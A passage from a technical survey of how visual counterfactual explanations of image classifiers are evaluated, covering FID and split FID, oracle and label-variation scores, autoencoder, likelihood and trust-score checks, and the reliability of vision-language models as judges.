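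The brightness scale affects IM2 because the denominator is the sum of the absolute pixel values. For a digit with 100 white pixels out of 784, this sum is 100 if black is 0 and white is 1. If black is −0.5 and white is 0.5, every pixel has an absolute value of 0.5 and the sum is 392. The same difference between the autoencoders' reconstructions then gives an IM2 almost four times lower. In the table, IM2 is between 3.7 and 8.6 times lower on the scale from −0.5 to 0.5.

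The methods ranked in the same order on both scales, but comparing scores from papers that use different scales can be misleading. Prototype search scored 0.53 on one scale and ECINN scored 1.47 on the other, so a reader who took these figures from two papers would choose the worse method. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that the IM2 values in two published papers differed by about a factor of ten, and think that different scales explain part of the difference.

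### Why FID favours small edits

If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average network features of two sets of images, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of those features, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

For a single feature with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the Fréchet Inception distance is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². The features usually come from Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Hvilshøj and colleagues worked with much smaller images and used 256 features from a network similar to the convolutional classifier in their experiments, so their values are not comparable with those in other papers.

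On MNIST with pixels from 0 to 1, pixel search had a better FID (24.92) than ECINN (37.89), although its edits were nearly adversarial and ECINN's digits were readable. The paper's text says that prototype search also beat ECINN, but its table gives prototype search an FID of 173.82, the worst of the three. On the portraits, ECINN was the most realistic method and had the best FID, 98.35, compared with 205.59 for pixel search and 484.08 for prototype search.

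A method that makes small edits gets a better FID when the comparison set contains the images it started from. A method that returned every input unchanged would have a perfect FID of 0 and a flip rate of 0. If the comparison set happens to include many portraits of people in hats, barely edited versions of those images will include just as many. A method that redraws the portraits loses some of this accidental similarity, even if every result looks real.

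Jeanneret and colleagues proposed split FID to remove this advantage. Farid and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Divide the test images into two halves.
2. Generate counterfactuals for one half and calculate their FID against the unedited images of the other half.
3. Swap the halves, repeat the calculation and average the two results.

The correction can change which method looks better. The table compares LDCE with ACE, a diffusion method that keeps its edits sparse. Each cell gives the ordinary FID followed by the split FID. The ACE figures are for the version that penalises the sum of absolute pixel differences.

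| Images | ACE | LDCE |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 84.5 → 122.7 | 84.2 → 107.2 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 70.2 → 100.5 | 71.0 → 91.8 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 93.6 → 156.7 | 102.7 → 140.7 |
| Portraits, smile | 3.21 → 20.2 | 13.6 → 25.8 |
| Portraits, age | 5.31 → 21.7 | 14.2 → 25.6 |

ACE had the better ordinary FID for the cheetahs and the domestic cats, but LDCE had the better split FID for both. On the portraits, ACE did better on both measures, though its lead for smiles fell from 10.4 in ordinary FID to 5.6 in split FID.

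All the values rise partly because even two sets of real photographs have an FID above zero. Suppose the network computes 2,048 features, each with a variance of 1, and each half contains 1,000 photographs. Without any editing, the expected squared distance between the two halves' average features is 2,048 × 2/1,000, or about 4.1, and the covariance term adds more. This lower limit depends on the number of images, so split FID is only comparable between tests of the same size.

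Splitting the data also doesn't fully remove the advantage of small edits. A method that changes nothing would reach the lower limit, about the best possible score, because its outputs are still real photographs. Methods that edit only a small region, such as RCSB, keep much of this advantage. Split FID therefore needs to be reported with a flip rate, and even the two together do not rule out adversarial edits.

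The choice of comparison set can cause a separate error. When all edits go in a single direction, the set must contain only real images of the target class. If every input is a 9 and every target is a 7, for example, comparing the results with other 9s would give better scores to failed edits. In the portrait experiments, the target was always the opposite of the current class, so both classes appeared among the originals and the counterfactuals.

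### Adversarial noise and robust features

FID is computed from the features of a neural network, so adversarial changes to images can distort it. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) changed each ImageNet picture by at most 0.01 per pixel, choosing the change that moved its Inception features as far as possible. The altered pictures looked the same as the originals, but the FID between the two sets was 7,929. They also adjusted random noise until its features matched those of real photographs. The result still looked like noise but had an FID of 1.05, better than any of the animal or portrait counterfactuals in the table above.

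Alfarra and colleagues deliberately attacked the Inception network. A counterfactual search follows the gradients of a different classifier, so it would normally disturb FID much less, and in the MNIST experiment the nearly adversarial edits hardly raised it. The attack shows that neither a high nor a low FID is proof of how the images look.

To fix this, they calculate FID with an adversarially trained Inception network. When they attacked this network with the same limit of 0.01, the robust FID reached only 21.0, or 4.5 with stronger adversarial training. It also rose steadily with blur, from 15.5 to 89.1 over four levels, so it should rise with the softness that an autoencoder adds. They do not report the ordinary FID for the same blurred images, so it is unclear whether the robust version measures blur better. However, robust features greatly widened the gap between REVISE and PCG in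 the geodesic study by Zaher and colleagues.

Using robust features doesn't change the statistical part of the score. FID still measures both how varied a set of images is and how realistic they are. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in real photographs and 0.5 in generated ones, the difference adds 0.25 to the score even if every generated image is flawless. Alfarra and colleagues adjusted a StyleGAN2 setting to make faces cleaner but less varied. The cleaner faces had an FID of 21.81, compared with 2.65 for the more varied ones, even though the varied faces had more visible faults. Robust FID also rated the cleaner faces worse, at 98.3 compared with 88.1.

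FID penalizes a set of generated images that lacks variety, and this has been presented as an error in the metric. The penalty seems reasonable for a generator that is supposed to reproduce the full range of human faces. But a radiologist who looks at one patient's counterfactual gains nothing from variety among other patients' counterfactuals.

A set-level score also does not depend on which counterfactual belongs to which input. If users submitted photographs of cats and a method returned a random photograph of a dog for each one, the method would have an excellent FID against real dogs. The classifier would also assign the target class to almost all of the returned images, but they would explain nothing about the cats.

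### The oracle score

Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed two scores that rely on additional classifiers. They assumed that adversarial edits are specific to one network, so a second network should respond mainly to changes that mean something. The oracle score is the share of counterfactuals on which the two agree:

Oracle = (1/|C|) · Σ 1[f(c) = o(c)]

C is the set of valid counterfactuals, f is the classifier being explained, and o is the oracle, a second classifier. The bracket is 1 if f and o give the same class and 0 otherwise. As written, the formula doesn't require that class to be the target. If a search for a 7 produced an image that both networks classify as a 1, it would count as a success.

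The table gives the oracle score, with FID in brackets.

| Images | Pixel search | Prototype search | ECINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST | 88.3% (252.5) | 55.5% (310.0) | 100.0% (0.12) |
| MNIST, pixels from −0.5 to 0.5 | 73.4% (50.2) | 37.7% (308.4) | 93.1% (90.7) |
| MNIST, pixels from 0 to 1 | 48.3% (24.9) | 38.5% (173.8) | 91.9% (37.9) |
| CelebA-HQ | 82.8% (205.6) | 32.8% (484.1) | 89.9% (98.4) |

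ECINN had the highest oracle score in every row, including the two MNIST rows where FID was misleading. On the portraits, the oracle score separated the methods much more clearly than IM1 did, but pixel search scored only seven points below ECINN. If pixel search's edits are nearly adversarial, most of them also fooled the oracle.

The choice of oracle probably contributed to this. It had the same architecture as the classifier that pixel search was explaining, but started from different random weights. Adversarial edits made for one network often also work on similar networks. ECINN had no such advantage because its invertible network has a different design. An oracle with a different architecture would have been a stricter test of pixel search and might have shown a wider gap.

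The score for pixel search was also unstable. Rescaling the pixels and retraining the oracle lowered it from 73.4% to 48.3% for the same edits, while ECINN's score changed by about one point. Hvilshøj and colleagues repeated the MNIST scoring with oracles trained from ten random starts and found statistically significant differences between methods under both pixel scalings, but all the oracles had the same architecture.

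A more serious problem is that the oracle score can penalise a faithful counterfactual. In the post-office example, a counterfactual that adds the printed bar to a 9 shows an auditor what is wrong with the classifier. An oracle trained on clean digits would still classify the image as a 9, so the counterfactual would count as a failure. An oracle trained on the same flawed scans would probably give the same label as the classifier. The score therefore depends on what the oracle has learned, and a low score may mean either that the edit is adversarial or that the classifier has a fault the oracle doesn't share.

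### The Label Variation Score

The other proposal shows which features an edit changed. It needs data with several labels per image, such as "smiling" and "lipstick", and a separate classifier o_l for every label l. The Label Variation Score (LVS) for one label is

LVS_l = (1/|X|) · Σ d_JS[o_l(x) ‖ o_l(c(x))]

where X is the set of test images, c(x) is the counterfactual for image x, and d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate the divergence, one averages the two predictions and takes the mean of their KL divergences from that average. If the probability of "lipstick" rises from 10% to 90%, the divergence is about 0.37. If it rises from 10% to 20%, it is only 0.01.

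A good counterfactual has a high LVS for the label it is meant to change and a low one for unrelated labels. On FakeMNIST, ECINN had a high score for the label shown by the strip and zero for the digit. The other two methods changed the strip's label less and wrongly altered the digit. On the portraits, ECINN had a larger effect on makeup, lipstick and attractiveness, and a small one on smiling and high cheekbones. Prototype search had less effect on all five labels, as one would expect if its edits were specific to the classifier under test.

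LVS gives more detail than the oracle score, but somebody has to decide which changes are acceptable. Hvilshøj and colleagues accept the change in lipstick because lipstick is a kind of makeup. The score also ignores the direction of a change, so a drop in the predicted probability of lipstick from 90% to 10% counts the same as a rise from 10% to 90%. It cannot detect changes in anything unlabelled, such as the background.

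The score also doesn't show where an unwanted change came from. In the earlier lipstick example, the search returned the same portrait for both classifiers, so their LVS for lipstick would be identical, even though only one of them relied on lipstick. Running the label classifiers on an unedited reconstruction would at least show how much of the change came from the autoencoder.

Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting a realism score such as FID together with LVS or the oracle score, so that a method has to do well on both. This would reveal the weakness of pixel search on MNIST, where it had a good FID but a poor oracle score. The random photographs of dogs would still score well, because they look real and any competent classifier would recognize them as dogs. Detecting them requires a comparison with the input.

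### Plausibility scores that disagree

In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tested five methods on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Two of the methods were pixel search and prototype search. The other three, Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE, search through the codes of a GAN. The researchers used nine networks and requested every possible target class for 100 images.

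Besides IM1 and IM2, they calculated Moran's I, a statistic from geography that measures whether neighbouring places have similar values:

I = (n/W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, x̄ is the average brightness and n is the number of pixels. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixels i and j touch, including at the corners, and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the weights. Moran's I is close to 1 when bright pixels lie next to bright ones and close to 0 when brightness is random. In one example, prototype search edited a 7 towards a 3 and left a checkerboard pattern in a corner, and Moran's I fell from 0.72 to 0.45.

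The table gives the MNIST averages. Lower is better for IM1 and IM2, and higher is better for Moran's I.

| Method | Success ratio | IM1 | IM2 | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 0.69 | 3.31 | 0.109 | 0.69 |
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 3.46 | 0.108 | 0.70 |
| PIECE | 0.27 | 3.03 | 0.088 | 0.70 |
| Pixel search | 0.61 | 1.60 | 0.111 | 0.68 |
| Prototype search | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.253 | 0.50 |

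Prototype search was the best method by IM1 and the worst by the other two scores. Van Looveren and Klaise invented both the method and IM1. The method minimises an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which may help it on IM1 because that score is built from reconstruction errors.

The IM1 averages are also unreliable. For the three GAN methods, the average is about 3 and the standard deviation about 10. IM1 cannot be negative, so a few very high values must account for much of the average. These occur when the autoencoder for the original class rebuilds an image almost perfectly, which makes the denominator nearly zero. Medians would have been more informative. On CIFAR-10, where such extremes were rare, IM1 was between 1.04 and 1.08 for pixel search and the three GAN methods, so it separated them as poorly as it had the methods on the portraits.

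The averages also cover different images for each method, because they include only counterfactuals that reached the target class. PIECE had a success ratio of 0.27, so its good IM2 score may partly reflect easier cases. The pixel and prototype methods explained networks written in one software library, while the GAN methods explained versions retrained in another, with accuracies up to 5.3 points apart on CIFAR-10. The earlier comparison with ECINN had a more serious form of this flaw.

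Moran's I needs no trained model and detects a checkerboard well, but blurring an image usually raises it, so an autoencoder that smears fine detail would score better than one that preserves it. Kareem and colleagues also suggest measuring how much Moran's I changes from the original image, with smaller changes counting as better. Pixel search was the best method on MNIST by this measure, which again favors edits that barely change anything.

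### Comparing methods without realism scores

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, from October 2026, leaves out FID, LPIPS, face similarity and pixel distance, and gives two reasons. Scores like FID are computed over a set of images, while a user receives a single explanation. Distance scores are better for an edit that spreads many small changes across the image, although a clear change to one feature would be more informative to the user.

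The paper's method, DiDAE, changes one direction at a time in the features of a large pretrained network and decodes the result with a diffusion model. To compare it with other methods, the researchers report how often an edit also changes the decision of a second network, as in the evaluation of SCE described earlier. Their non-adversarial flip rate is

NAFR = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(c) = y′] · 1[s(c) = y′]

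where N is the number of inputs, y′ is the target class and s is a separately trained copy of the classifier. Unlike the oracle score, it counts failed edits against the method and requires the target class. The copy also learns to imitate f instead of learning the correct labels, so it should respond to the bar in the post-office example and accept a counterfactual that exposes it.

The paper itself explains how NAFR can go wrong. A pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass, and so would a method that returned the same typical image of the target class for every input. The researchers therefore give most weight to the gain from retraining the classifier with the counterfactuals:

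Gain = (A_after − A_before) / (1 − A_before)

A is the average accuracy over all combinations of the class and the misleading feature, such as blond men, blond women, and men and women with other hair colours. If retraining raises A from 57% to 64%, the gain is 7 of the 43 percentage points between 57% and 100%, or about 16%. Retraining on edits that mean nothing to a person should produce no gain, because the classifier should learn nothing from them.

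The table shows five methods on a hair-colour classifier that had learned to rely on gender. The non-adversarial rate counts only the edits that changed the original classifier's decision.

| Method | NAFR | Non-adversarial rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion autoencoder | 53.6% | 95.4% | 5.0% |
| DiME | 19.5% | 19.9% | 16.0% |
| FastDiME | 8.4% | 28.5% | 13.1% |
| SCE | 96.5% | 96.5% | 23.4% |
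| DiDAE | 58.9% | 82.7% | 35.5% |

The diffusion autoencoder's edits nearly always flipped the second network's prediction, but retraining with them gave a gain of only 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 13.8 points between runs. The autoencoder changes hair, gender and makeup together, so the classifier cannot learn from its images which of them matters. SCE had by far the highest NAFR, but often by adding masks and textures that made the faces look unnatural, which neither flip-based score penalised.

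The results support using gain as the main score, with some reservations. The figures for SCE and DiME come from a single run each, and SCE and DiDAE share a lead author. Gain can also be high when most counterfactuals fail. On the artificial squares, DiME had a NAFR of 8.0% and a gain of 69.1%, probably because a few good examples are enough to correct such a simple classifier. Measuring gain also requires a simulated user who knows the correct answers and test data with enough examples of every combination, and someone auditing a classifier for unknown faults may have neither.

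Leaving out realism scores also means that the comparison doesn't measure whether the portraits look real. The researchers instead print every attempt for 16 randomly chosen portraits so that readers can judge for themselves, and they leave a blinded study with human viewers to future work. Random examples are more informative than a misleading FID, but 16 portraits are too few to show how often a method fails. The objection to set-level scores also applies to gain. Each value describes the combined effect of about 1,000 counterfactuals, so it can be high even if many of the individual images would mislead a viewer.

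## Checks on a single counterfactual image

A radiologist must accept or reject an individual edited X-ray, whatever the method's average score. Several checks score a single image, for example by its distance from the nearest real image of the target class.

### Setting a threshold with real images

Such a number means little until the user knows what real images receive. A threshold can come from held-out images:

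1. Set aside real images of the target class that played no part in training the classifier or any model the check uses.
2. Calculate the number for each of them.
3. Choose what share of real images the check may wrongly reject, for example 5%, and place the threshold there.

Suppose the post office has 200 held-out scans of real 7s and wants to check a 9 that a method has edited into a 7. If the check measures distance to the nearest training 7, the threshold is the distance that ten of the 200 scans exceed. The held-out scans must all be 7s, because an imperceptibly altered 9 can pass a check whose threshold is based on digits of every kind.

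If five independent checks each reject 5% of real images, a user who rejects any image that fails at least one check will reject about 23% of real images. Setting each check to reject 1% keeps the total to at most 5%. But when the thresholds are set from 200 scans, only two scans lie beyond each threshold, so where it falls depends heavily on chance.

The threshold controls only how often real images fail. To measure how often bad images pass, the user needs images with known faults, such as adversarial examples, blurred photographs and unedited images of the original class. The threshold also becomes unreliable if someone makes many counterfactuals and keeps one that passes. If each bad image has a 10% chance of passing, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will pass.

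### Reconstruction error as a test and a penalty

An autoencoder trained on real images should reconstruct a real image well and a malformed one badly. To check whether the finished counterfactual c resembles a real image, the user encodes and decodes it and calculates ‖c − AE(c)‖². The null-edit test applies the same operation to the input to find out what the autoencoder does to a real image.

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, used this error as a penalty during the search. They look for the smallest addition to an image that would change its class. For a handwritten 3, the answer might be a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5. With x₀ for the image and δ for the addition, the search minimises

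c · L(x₀ + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖²

Here c, β and γ are weights. The loss L falls until another class scores higher than the original class by a set margin. The two middle terms keep the addition small and limit it to few pixels, and the last term is the reconstruction error. The search changes pixels directly, so the autoencoder influences the result but does not generate it.

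Dhurandhar and colleagues used the penalty only on digits. They left it out for brain scans because they had too few scans for such high-dimensional data. Anyone testing a counterfactual of a rare disease may face the same shortage.

*DA-DGCEx* (Labaien, de Carlos and Zugasti, 2021) moved the penalty into training. Its generator takes a digit and a target class and returns a counterfactual in a single pass. A second autoencoder, whose weights stay fixed, is used to compute the reconstruction error. Adding this penalty lowered the generator's average IM1 from 1.40 to 1.21 and its IM2 by about a fifth. This is weak evidence of better digits, because both scores also depend on how well autoencoders rebuild an image. The results don't include how often the counterfactuals changed the predicted class, so the penalty may have made some edits too small to change it.

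Reconstruction error is not an independent test of a counterfactual if the search that produced it minimised that same error. A similar problem arises when the user tests a decoded counterfactual with the autoencoder that generated it, since that autoencoder can probably reconstruct it. An independent test requires a separately trained autoencoder.

### Perfect reconstruction far from the data

Even a separate autoencoder can reconstruct a malformed image with low error. Suppose ordinary data points lie close to the line segment between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a linear autoencoder keeps only the position along the line through those endpoints. It encodes a point (a, b) as the average m = (a + b)/2 and decodes m as (m, m).

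| Point | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4), an ordinary point | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 |
| (10, 10), far from all the data | (10, 10) | 0 |

The second point lies about 12.7 from the end of the segment, yet its error falls under any upper limit that ordinary points meet. If the numbers were pixel values between 0 and 1, a range check would catch it. But a range check would miss an image that combines ordinary strokes in an unusual way while every pixel stays within the range.

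Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a fully trained linear autoencoder reproduces every point on the flat surface it has fitted to the data, however far that point is from the data. They expect something similar from networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Beyond the edge of the data, no more units switch on or off, so the network can behave like a linear one.

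They then looked for such failures in an autoencoder with a two-number code, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of codes, passed each image through the autoencoder again and measured the error. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014. The lowest error for any training digit was 8.47, about 600 times higher.

Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training digits. This failure to flag a mixture is more worrying for counterfactuals, because a search that stops just across the classifier's boundary tends to return such images.

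Bouman and Heskes deliberately searched for failures and used very short codes, so their examples don't show how often a bad counterfactual would pass a reconstruction-error check. The failures also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. One low-error region with few training digits contained slanted 1s, which are valid digits.

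Also requiring a minimum error would help in some cases. Both malformed digits had errors far below those of all the training digits, so a minimum would have excluded them. This wouldn't work in the example with the line, where an ordinary point such as (0.5, 0.5) also has an error of 0. Bouman and Heskes recommend that, before relying on an autoencoder, users search for malformed images that it reconstructs well. If the code is too long to search on a grid, they suggest following the gradient.

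The test can also reject good images. If the autoencoder cannot reproduce a thin bright line, a real X-ray with such a line has a higher reconstruction error than the same X-ray without it. A blurred counterfactual may therefore pass more easily than a sharp real image.

### Likelihood under a generative model

A model that assigns a density to every image seems to offer a more direct test. The user trains it on the target class, calculates log p(c | y′) for the counterfactual and compares the result with the values for held-out images.

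Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues use a flow in this way for tabular data in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*. Their search adds the penalty max(δ − p(x′ | y′), 0), which is zero once the density reaches a threshold δ. They set δ to the median density of the training data. This is a reasonable target for a search, but as a test it would reject about half of all real examples. The fifth percentile is a more sensible threshold for accepting or rejecting an image.

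A high likelihood doesn't guarantee that an image resembles the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on one set of images and tested it on another. The table gives the average bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean a higher likelihood.

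| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.464 | 2.389 (photographed house numbers) |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave house numbers a higher likelihood than new pictures of animals and vehicles. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value amounts to about 3,300 bits per picture. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same ranking with variational autoencoders and with PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. It did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers gave them the higher likelihood.

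Nalisnick and colleagues trace the gap partly to how much the two kinds of image vary. A Gaussian illustrates the effect. Suppose a model has learned that each of 3,072 values has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Images whose values have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.5 get an average log density that is higher by

3,072 × (1 − 0.25)/2 = 1,152

although almost no training image varies so little. A counterfactual that has lost contrast or fine texture could gain likelihood in the same way.

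Upper and lower limits on likelihood would help here too, because the foreign images had systematically higher likelihoods. An edited digit is also much closer to the training data than a house number is to a photograph of a dog. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out using likelihood to find crude faults, but a high likelihood is poor evidence that an edit is good.

### Distance to real images

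The user can also compare the counterfactual with real images, which needs no generative model. According to Wielopolski and colleagues, earlier work often checked a counterfactual's plausibility using its nearest neighbours in the data. For a counterfactual 7, for example, the user can measure its average distance to the five nearest training 7s and compare that with the same average for held-out 7s.

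Pixel-by-pixel distance between images can be misleading. In the earlier example of a thin bright line, an image with a sharp line one pixel out of place has a larger error than a blank image.

Comparing features from a trained network reduces this problem, because such features usually change less when a line moves slightly. The features should come from a robust network, as in the semantic margin. If they came from the classifier being explained, the measure would share that classifier's vulnerabilities.

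Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, recommend trust scores, which Jiang and colleagues developed. The trust score of an image is

T = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class

Suppose the classifier labels an altered 9 as a 7, and the image is 2 away from the nearest real 9s and 5 away from the nearest real 7s. T is then 2/5, or 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the user should reject the image. The threshold is set so that 95% of held-out 7s have a higher T.

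Delaney and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on MNIST digits. The clothing had significantly lower trust scores than new digits, though this was an easy test because clothing looks nothing like digits. They also computed trust scores for counterfactuals. In their example, the network had mistaken a 5 for a 3, and different methods edited the image until the network labelled it correctly. Prototype search returned a blurry image with a trust score of 1.00, compared with 1.18 for the nearest real 5 in the training data.

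A ratio of distances can be high even when an image is far from all the data. An image at a distance of 50 from one class and 40 from the other scores 1.25, more than the real image of a 5, even if ordinary digits lie within a distance of 5 from their neighbours. The user therefore also needs the distance itself.

In the same experiment, counterfactuals found by pixel search had almost the same trust scores as the misclassified inputs. A tiny edit to an unusual input produces an equally unusual counterfactual. If the original photograph already fails the check, its counterfactual's failure doesn't prove that the edit introduced the problem.

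The real 5 did well because it was real, but it may differ from the input in many ways at once, like the real frames in the Space Invaders experiment. Delaney and colleagues add that retrieving a real image is often impractical when the images are poorly aligned or the training set has little variety.

### The classifier's own uncertainty

A classifier's reported probability is the easiest number to obtain but one of the least reliable. In the clothing test, the network often assigned a probability of about 99% to a shirt being the digit 8. Rescaling the probabilities to match the classifier's accuracy on familiar images doesn't reliably fix this for unfamiliar ones.

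Delaney and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off units and was also used in the experiment with human drawings. The user runs the classifier 100 times and records the average probability of the target class and the spread between runs. With prototype search, the edited 5 had an average of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.99 and 0.03 for the real 5.

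The spread separates two reasons for doubt. If Θ stands for the units that remain switched on, the total variance of the predicted label y is

V(y | x) = V[E(y | x, Θ)] + E[V(y | x, Θ)]

The variance between runs tends to be high when an image is unlike the training data. The average variance within a run is high when the image is ambiguous. Let y be 1 for "7" and 0 for any other label, and compare two images with an average probability of 0.5:

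| Probability of "7" | Variance between runs | Average variance within a run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every run | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 in half the runs, 0.01 in the rest | 0.2401 | 0.0099 | 0.25 |

Someone who looked only at the average would treat both images the same way, although the first is probably a borderline digit and the second is probably an unfamiliar picture.

Held-out images can provide a lower limit for the average probability and an upper limit for the spread. But most real 7s are far from the decision boundary, and some methods, such as Latent-CF, stop as soon as the class changes. A probability limit based on real 7s would reject many of these methods' images, even well-drawn ones, for being close to the boundary. The limit on the spread is more useful for these methods.

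Low uncertainty is no evidence that the classifier is right. A classifier that has learned to rely on the printed bar in the post-office scans may be confident in every run when the bar appears. The procedure also requires dropout layers, which not every classifier has.

*Output Similarity*, an entry in an online catalogue of scores by the German AI research centre DFKI, describes a related check by Plumb and colleagues. The check accepts a counterfactual if the classifier's output for it is within a tolerance ε of the output for at least one real image of the target class. ε can be set using held-out images, but the test is very easy to pass. If the classifier labels an adversarial example 7 with 99% confidence, its output will be close to its outputs for many real 7s.

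### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text, so it can rate a counterfactual much as a person would, without the need to recruit viewers for an odd-one-out test. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate validity, sparsity, proximity and realism from 1 to 10, then averaged the four ratings. The paper's method, CECAS, scored highest on seven of eight sets of images. On portraits edited to add or remove a smile, for example, it scored 8.24, compared with 8.14 for ACE and 7.49 for DiME.

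GPT-4o received the images and the target class but no information about the classifier, so its ratings cover only what a viewer can see in the pictures. It rated validity by whether the attribute change looked convincing, so a portrait that looks happier can score 10 even if the classifier still labels it "not smiling". It rated sparsity by whether irrelevant attributes stayed the same, but their relevance depends on the classifier. A judge would therefore probably mark down the printed bar on a 9, just as an oracle trained on clean digits would.

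Qiao and colleagues don't compare the ratings with human ratings. The prompts also present whole sets of originals and counterfactuals, so they would need rewording for a single pair. The prompt for road scenes describes the scenes as "animal images".

Later research suggests that these models assess realism unevenly. In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 20 of them whether pictures contained a visible artefact, such as a malformed hand. The test used 475 generated images with an obvious fault and 356 real photographs.

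| Judge | Faulty images it flagged | Real photographs it passed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 47.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% |

Suppose that one counterfactual in five has such a fault and that the judges flag sound ones as often as real photographs. Only a third of the images that Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged would then be faulty, compared with about three-quarters for Flash Lite. Testing on held-out photographs would reveal Gemini 3.1 Pro's false alarms. GPT-5.4 passed every photograph but missed nearly every fault, so revealing its weakness would require images with known faults.

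Detecting a fault is also easier than locating and describing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did all three correctly in only 53% of the faulty images. People did so in every image, partly because Zhang and colleagues had chosen faults that are obvious to them. Subtler faults, such as slightly softened skin, might be harder for both people and the model.

Agreement with people was higher in other experiments. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) compared two models with human raters on 1,000 generated images. The models' agreement with the raters was 0.71 and 0.76, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people in 82% of judgements about human anatomy.

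The average can hide large differences between tasks. *ACE-LoRA* (2026), which is unrelated to the counterfactual method ACE, had a model and human experts rank pairs of edited images by naturalness. They agreed on 85% of pairs overall, but on only 56% for one type of edit and 97% for another. The figures for individual tasks are imprecise because each task had 15 edited images.

None of these experiments used explanations of an image classifier. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tested three language models as judges of counterfactual explanations, but those explanations were of text, and all three models' ratings correlated weakly or negatively with people's ratings. Success at spotting deformed hands may therefore not carry over to judging explanations.

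For a single image, a judge's stability matters as much as its average accuracy. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) tested five judges on 1,196 edited images. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 rated the same edit again, the ratings moved by roughly 1 to 1.5 points out of 10. The other three judges' ratings moved by less than half a point. A single rating of 7 from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 is therefore hard to tell apart from an 8.

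Irrelevant information also influenced the ratings. All five judges gave higher marks after reading an invented claim that most people liked the edit. When judges chose between two edits, swapping the order of the images reversed up to 60.9% of the choices, while repeating the question reversed at most 10.5%. Adding a small sticker to the picture also changed the ratings considerably, but this is less clearly an error because one of the ratings was for how well the edit preserved the original's details.

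Someone who uses such a judge on one counterfactual should ask several times, present the original and the edit in both orders, and leave out the name of the method. Mixing in real photographs and images with known faults would show how often the judge raises false alarms and how many faults it misses. The user can also adapt the judge to the faults of a particular generator. *ArtifactLens* (2026) does this for artefacts in pictures of people and reports that a few hundred labelled images are enough.
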